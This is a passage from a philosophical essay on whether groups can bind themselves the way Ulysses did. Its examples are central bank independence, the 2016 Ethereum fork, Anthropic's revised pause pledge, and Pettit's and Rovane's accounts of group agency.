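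His other argument was that the people who write a constitution lose control of what happens when judges apply it. Ulysses gave his crew precise orders, but judges have to use their own judgment to decide what an abstract phrase such as "freedom of speech" covers in cases its authors never imagined.

Kis accepts both differences but rejects Waldron's conclusion. He notes that the same arguments would count against an elected legislature, which Waldron supports, because representatives may disagree with most citizens and do not take orders from them. Kis also argues that people can have good reason to bind themselves even without weakness of will, since one procedure may be more likely than another to produce correct decisions. For example, a club might require two signatures on every cheque even though it expects all its treasurers to be honest and sober. This broader account of self-binding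 still depends on a prediction that the group will sometimes decide badly.

### A person as a small society

Ainslie and Schelling both doubted that an individual is as unified as these contrasts suggest. Schelling described smokers who act as if they were two people, one who wants healthy lungs and another who adores tobacco, with each in charge at different times. Ainslie treated self-control as a kind of bargaining between a person's interests at successive moments. On their view, the Ulysses who sailed from Circe's island also bound someone else, the later Ulysses who heard the Sirens and objected, as an outvoted minority might.

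If we still call this self-binding, we can't deny that a group binds itself merely because one part of it restrains another. But the parallel has limits. The Ulysses who begged for release survived because of the ropes and could later be glad of them, whereas the club member stuck with the dinghy gets nothing in return. Ulysses also knew that he would be the one struggling against the mast, so he had reason to make the ropes no tighter than necessary. A party that expects to lose the next election has no such reason when it limits what the next government may spend.

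The parallel with a person binding themselves is closest when the same people make a rule, feel its restraint and benefit from it. For example, if all the families in a fishing village agree to land no more than fifty crates a week, each will be tempted to exceed the limit, and each will have more fish to catch in five years.

### What an observer should check

To decide whether a collective has bound itself, an observer can therefore ask four questions:

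1. Did the group itself predict that it would act badly, or did somebody else, as with Darius's officials?
2. Does the limit survive when the members change? If it lasts only while its author is in charge, it may be her self-control and not the group's.
3. Did it hold when keeping it became costly? A spending limit that has never stopped anyone from spending has not yet shown that it can.
4. Did the people who adopted it expect it to restrain their own conduct?

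Favourable answers to the second and fourth questions can conflict. As the membership changes, fewer of the people bound by a limit are the ones who chose it, as Jefferson complained. There is still some reason to call the limit the group's own if newcomers defend it, explain it to others and renew it when they could let it lapse. If they obey only because repeal is too difficult, the limit looks more like one imposed by outsiders.

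### Central banks

In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described how a government can do badly even if it is rational and its preferences never change. Suppose unions and employers agree wages for the year on the basis of the inflation they expect, *e*, and the government then chooses actual inflation, *i*. Unexpected inflation makes labour cheaper and so creates jobs, but inflation also does harm. One simple way to represent the government's loss is:

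loss = i²/2 − 4(i − e)

| | Government chooses 0% | Government chooses 4% |
|---|---|---|
| People expect 0% | 0 | −8 |
| People expect 4% | 16 | 8 |

Whatever people expect, 4 per cent inflation gives the government a better result than zero. People can work this out, so they expect 4 per cent and set wages accordingly. The government then chooses 4 per cent and ends up with a loss of 8 and no extra jobs. If it could commit itself to zero inflation, it would have no loss.

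Kay credits models like this one with making the case for central bank independence. A government that gives control of interest rates to a bank committed to stable prices gives up the power to surprise everyone. Like the Schelling general's burning of the bridge, the arrangement works only if other people know about it, because its benefit comes from their expectations.

In a 1993 paper, Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared industrialised countries from 1955 to 1988. Inflation averaged about 3 per cent in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and more than 7 per cent in Italy, Spain and New Zealand, whose banks were among the least independent. The economist Adam Posen doubted that independence was the cause. He argued that powerful interests that strongly oppose inflation will protect the central bank and also press for low inflation in other ways.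 If he was right, the low inflation is not evidence that central bank independence bound these governments.

On 6 May 1997, five days after Labour won a general election, the new British chancellor, Gordon Brown, gave the Bank of England the power to set interest rates, which chancellors had previously set themselves. He said he wanted to free these decisions from short-term political pressure. Economists had made the general prediction, much as Circe warned Ulysses, but Brown applied it to the office he had just entered and expected to keep for years. He was therefore binding himself, whereas an outgoing chancellor would have been binding his opponents. Brown also had a reason to reassure lenders who distrusted Labour, so fear of his own party's weakness may not have been his only motive.

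Parliament put the arrangement into law in 1998, and it survived changes of governing party in 2010 and 2024. Consumer price inflation reached 11.1 per cent in October 2022, and the Bank raised its rate from 0.1 per cent in December 2021 to 5.25 per cent in August 2023. Mortgages became much more expensive in the year before the July 2024 election. The 1998 law lets the Treasury give the Bank orders in extreme economic circumstances, but the government did not override the Bank's rate, and it lost the election. This is good evidence that the limit held under political pressure, although it did not guarantee low inflation.

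### The Ethereum fork

Ethereum is a network of computers that keep a shared record of who owns what and run programs that can hold and pay out its currency, ether. Its developers advertised that programs on it would run exactly as written, with no possibility of interference. They had predicted that whoever controlled such a record would be tempted to alter it, and they designed the network so that no single person could.

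In 2016 thousands of people put ether worth about $150 million into The DAO, an investment fund that existed only as a program on the Ethereum network. Its terms gave the code precedence over any description of what the code was supposed to do. On 17 June someone exploited a flaw in the program to withdraw about 3.6 million ether, worth roughly $50 million. A waiting period in the program kept the thief from spending it for several weeks, so everyone else had time to debate what to do.

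One side wanted to change the network's software so the investors could get their money back. The other held that a record people rewrite when they dislike its contents is no better than the banks Ethereum was supposed to improve on. The developers consulted an online poll that weighted each vote by the ether behind it. About 87 per cent of the weighted vote favoured the change, but only about 5 per cent of all ether took part. The developers then made the change the default setting in the main software, so anyone who updated without choosing a setting adopted the fork. It took effect on 20 July.

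Most of the network had broken its commitment the first time keeping it was expensive. But some participants kept it by refusing the change and running the old version, in which the thief still had the ether. They called this version Ethereum Classic. It was less secure because most of the computing power that protected the record had gone to the other version, and in 2019 and 2020 attackers rewrote parts of the Classic record and spent the same coins twice.

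It is hard to say whom the original promise bound, because anyone could join the network and nobody could force the others to follow a given version. The reversal might count in favour of agency under another test. A network that could only run its programs as written would be like the street lamps that never changed their rules, whereas this one found a new way to return the money. But the developers wrote the change and set the default, and because turnout was so low, they may have been the only group that acted together.

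### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In September 2023 the AI company Anthropic published a policy under which it would pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures failed to keep up with them. The company had predicted a failure of its own and limited its own conduct, although it also hoped that competitors would adopt a similar policy. This is the clearest of the three cases on the first and last of the four questions.

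The policy led Anthropic to introduce stricter security for its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because the company could not rule out that the model had reached a capability level that required it. But from October 2024, the policy also allowed Anthropic to consider lowering its safeguards if a rival was about to reach a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards.

In February 2026 a new version dropped the pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. *Transformer* covered the change under the headline *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). The argument for such a condition is that one developer's pause may make nobody safer if less careful developers continue. The obvious criticism is that competition was the main temptation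 to break the pledge, and a promise to stop restrains a company very little if it lapses whenever stopping would hurt its competitive position.

Even if a unilateral pause would be useless, the pledge might still have failed to bind the company. In Elster's terms, the pledge was close to a resolution, with the company's reputation as a side bet, because the company could rewrite the policy itself. A pledge that only an outside body could release the company from would have tested the third question better.

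Anthropic has since restrained itself in other ways. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it described halting external cyber evaluations and pausing some of its riskier training for several weeks. A company can respond cautiously to present problems like this without having bound itself beforehand. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, and according to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators regardless of what other companies did. Embedded evaluators could at least make it harder to drop a safeguard unnoticed, which is how Elster's smoker uses his friends. How much they bind Anthropic will depend on whether it can remove them.

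### Commitment as part of being a group agent

Pettit lists the ability to make and honour commitments as the last of five elements of group agency. The others are flexibility in pursuing goals, members' acquiescence in their roles, a voice that members accept as speaking for the group, and a procedure for constructing that voice when it is not one person's. He concedes that, strictly speaking, these four might be enough for a group agent to form. But he thinks any group that has them will inevitably be able to commit itself through its spokespersons, and will probably need to in order to deal with customers, creditors and staff.

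Pettit uses "commitment" as game theorists do, to mean staking something on one's words. This limits one's options, but it needn't involve self-distrust. A firm that promises delivery by Friday may be sure it will deliver and only want to convince the customer. A promise is therefore evidence of self-binding only if the group also expected to be tempted to break it.

The philosopher Carol Rovane gives commitment a more basic role in *The Bounds of Agency* (1998). She argues that an agent exists where there is a commitment to a project that requires unified deliberation. Such a project requires whoever pursues it to resolve contradictions, rank competing aims and accept the consequences from a single point of view. On this account, the boundaries of a human body do not settle the boundaries of an agent. Two historians writing a book together might form one agent for the purposes of the book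 if they work out a joint opinion on each disputed point instead of writing alternate chapters. Rovane accepts that a single human being could also contain several agents.

Pettit's group agent can commit itself once it has a voice. Rovane's exists only because its members are committed to a shared project, so it ends if they give that project up. On her view, it would make little sense after the fork to ask whether Ethereum had kept its word, because even if there had been one agent before, there were now two projects, each with a claim to be its continuation. Her account is harder for an observer to apply, because commitment to unity is not directly visible. An observer can look for the work that this commitment requires, such as a group revisiting its votes when they conflict.

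### When a group breaks its word

A broken commitment does not by itself count against agency. People who quit smoking and start again after a month are still agents, and calling them weak-willed assumes that they have a will. Pettit expects both persons and groups to fall short often, and to own up or apologise when they have no excuse.

Rothwell separates breaking a commitment from undoing it. A club that spends its emergency fund on a party has broken its rule about emergencies. If it first votes to abolish the fund, using the procedure it agreed on, it has undone the rule. Anthropic had never claimed its policy was final, so it could say that it had undone a commitment by publishing a new version. In Pettit's terms, the company would be treating the pledge as an avowal, which leaves one free to change one's mind. People who had taken the pledge as a promise could reasonably say the company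 broke it. Undoing a commitment can also be weakness, if the group changes the rule just when it becomes burdensome and has learned nothing new since making it.

A broken commitment would count against a group's agency if it made no difference to what the group did next. Suppose a firm's press officer announces that it has dropped a supplier, just as the purchasing department renews the contract. If the firm never asks the department to explain, and its next announcement is contradicted in the same way, the observer has found no evidence of a will that the firm was too weak to carry out. Suppose instead that the purchasing manager cancels the contract when she learns of the announcement, and the firm then requires the press office to sign off new contracts with that supplier. The firm's first attempt to bind itself failed, but it has responded by binding itself more securely.
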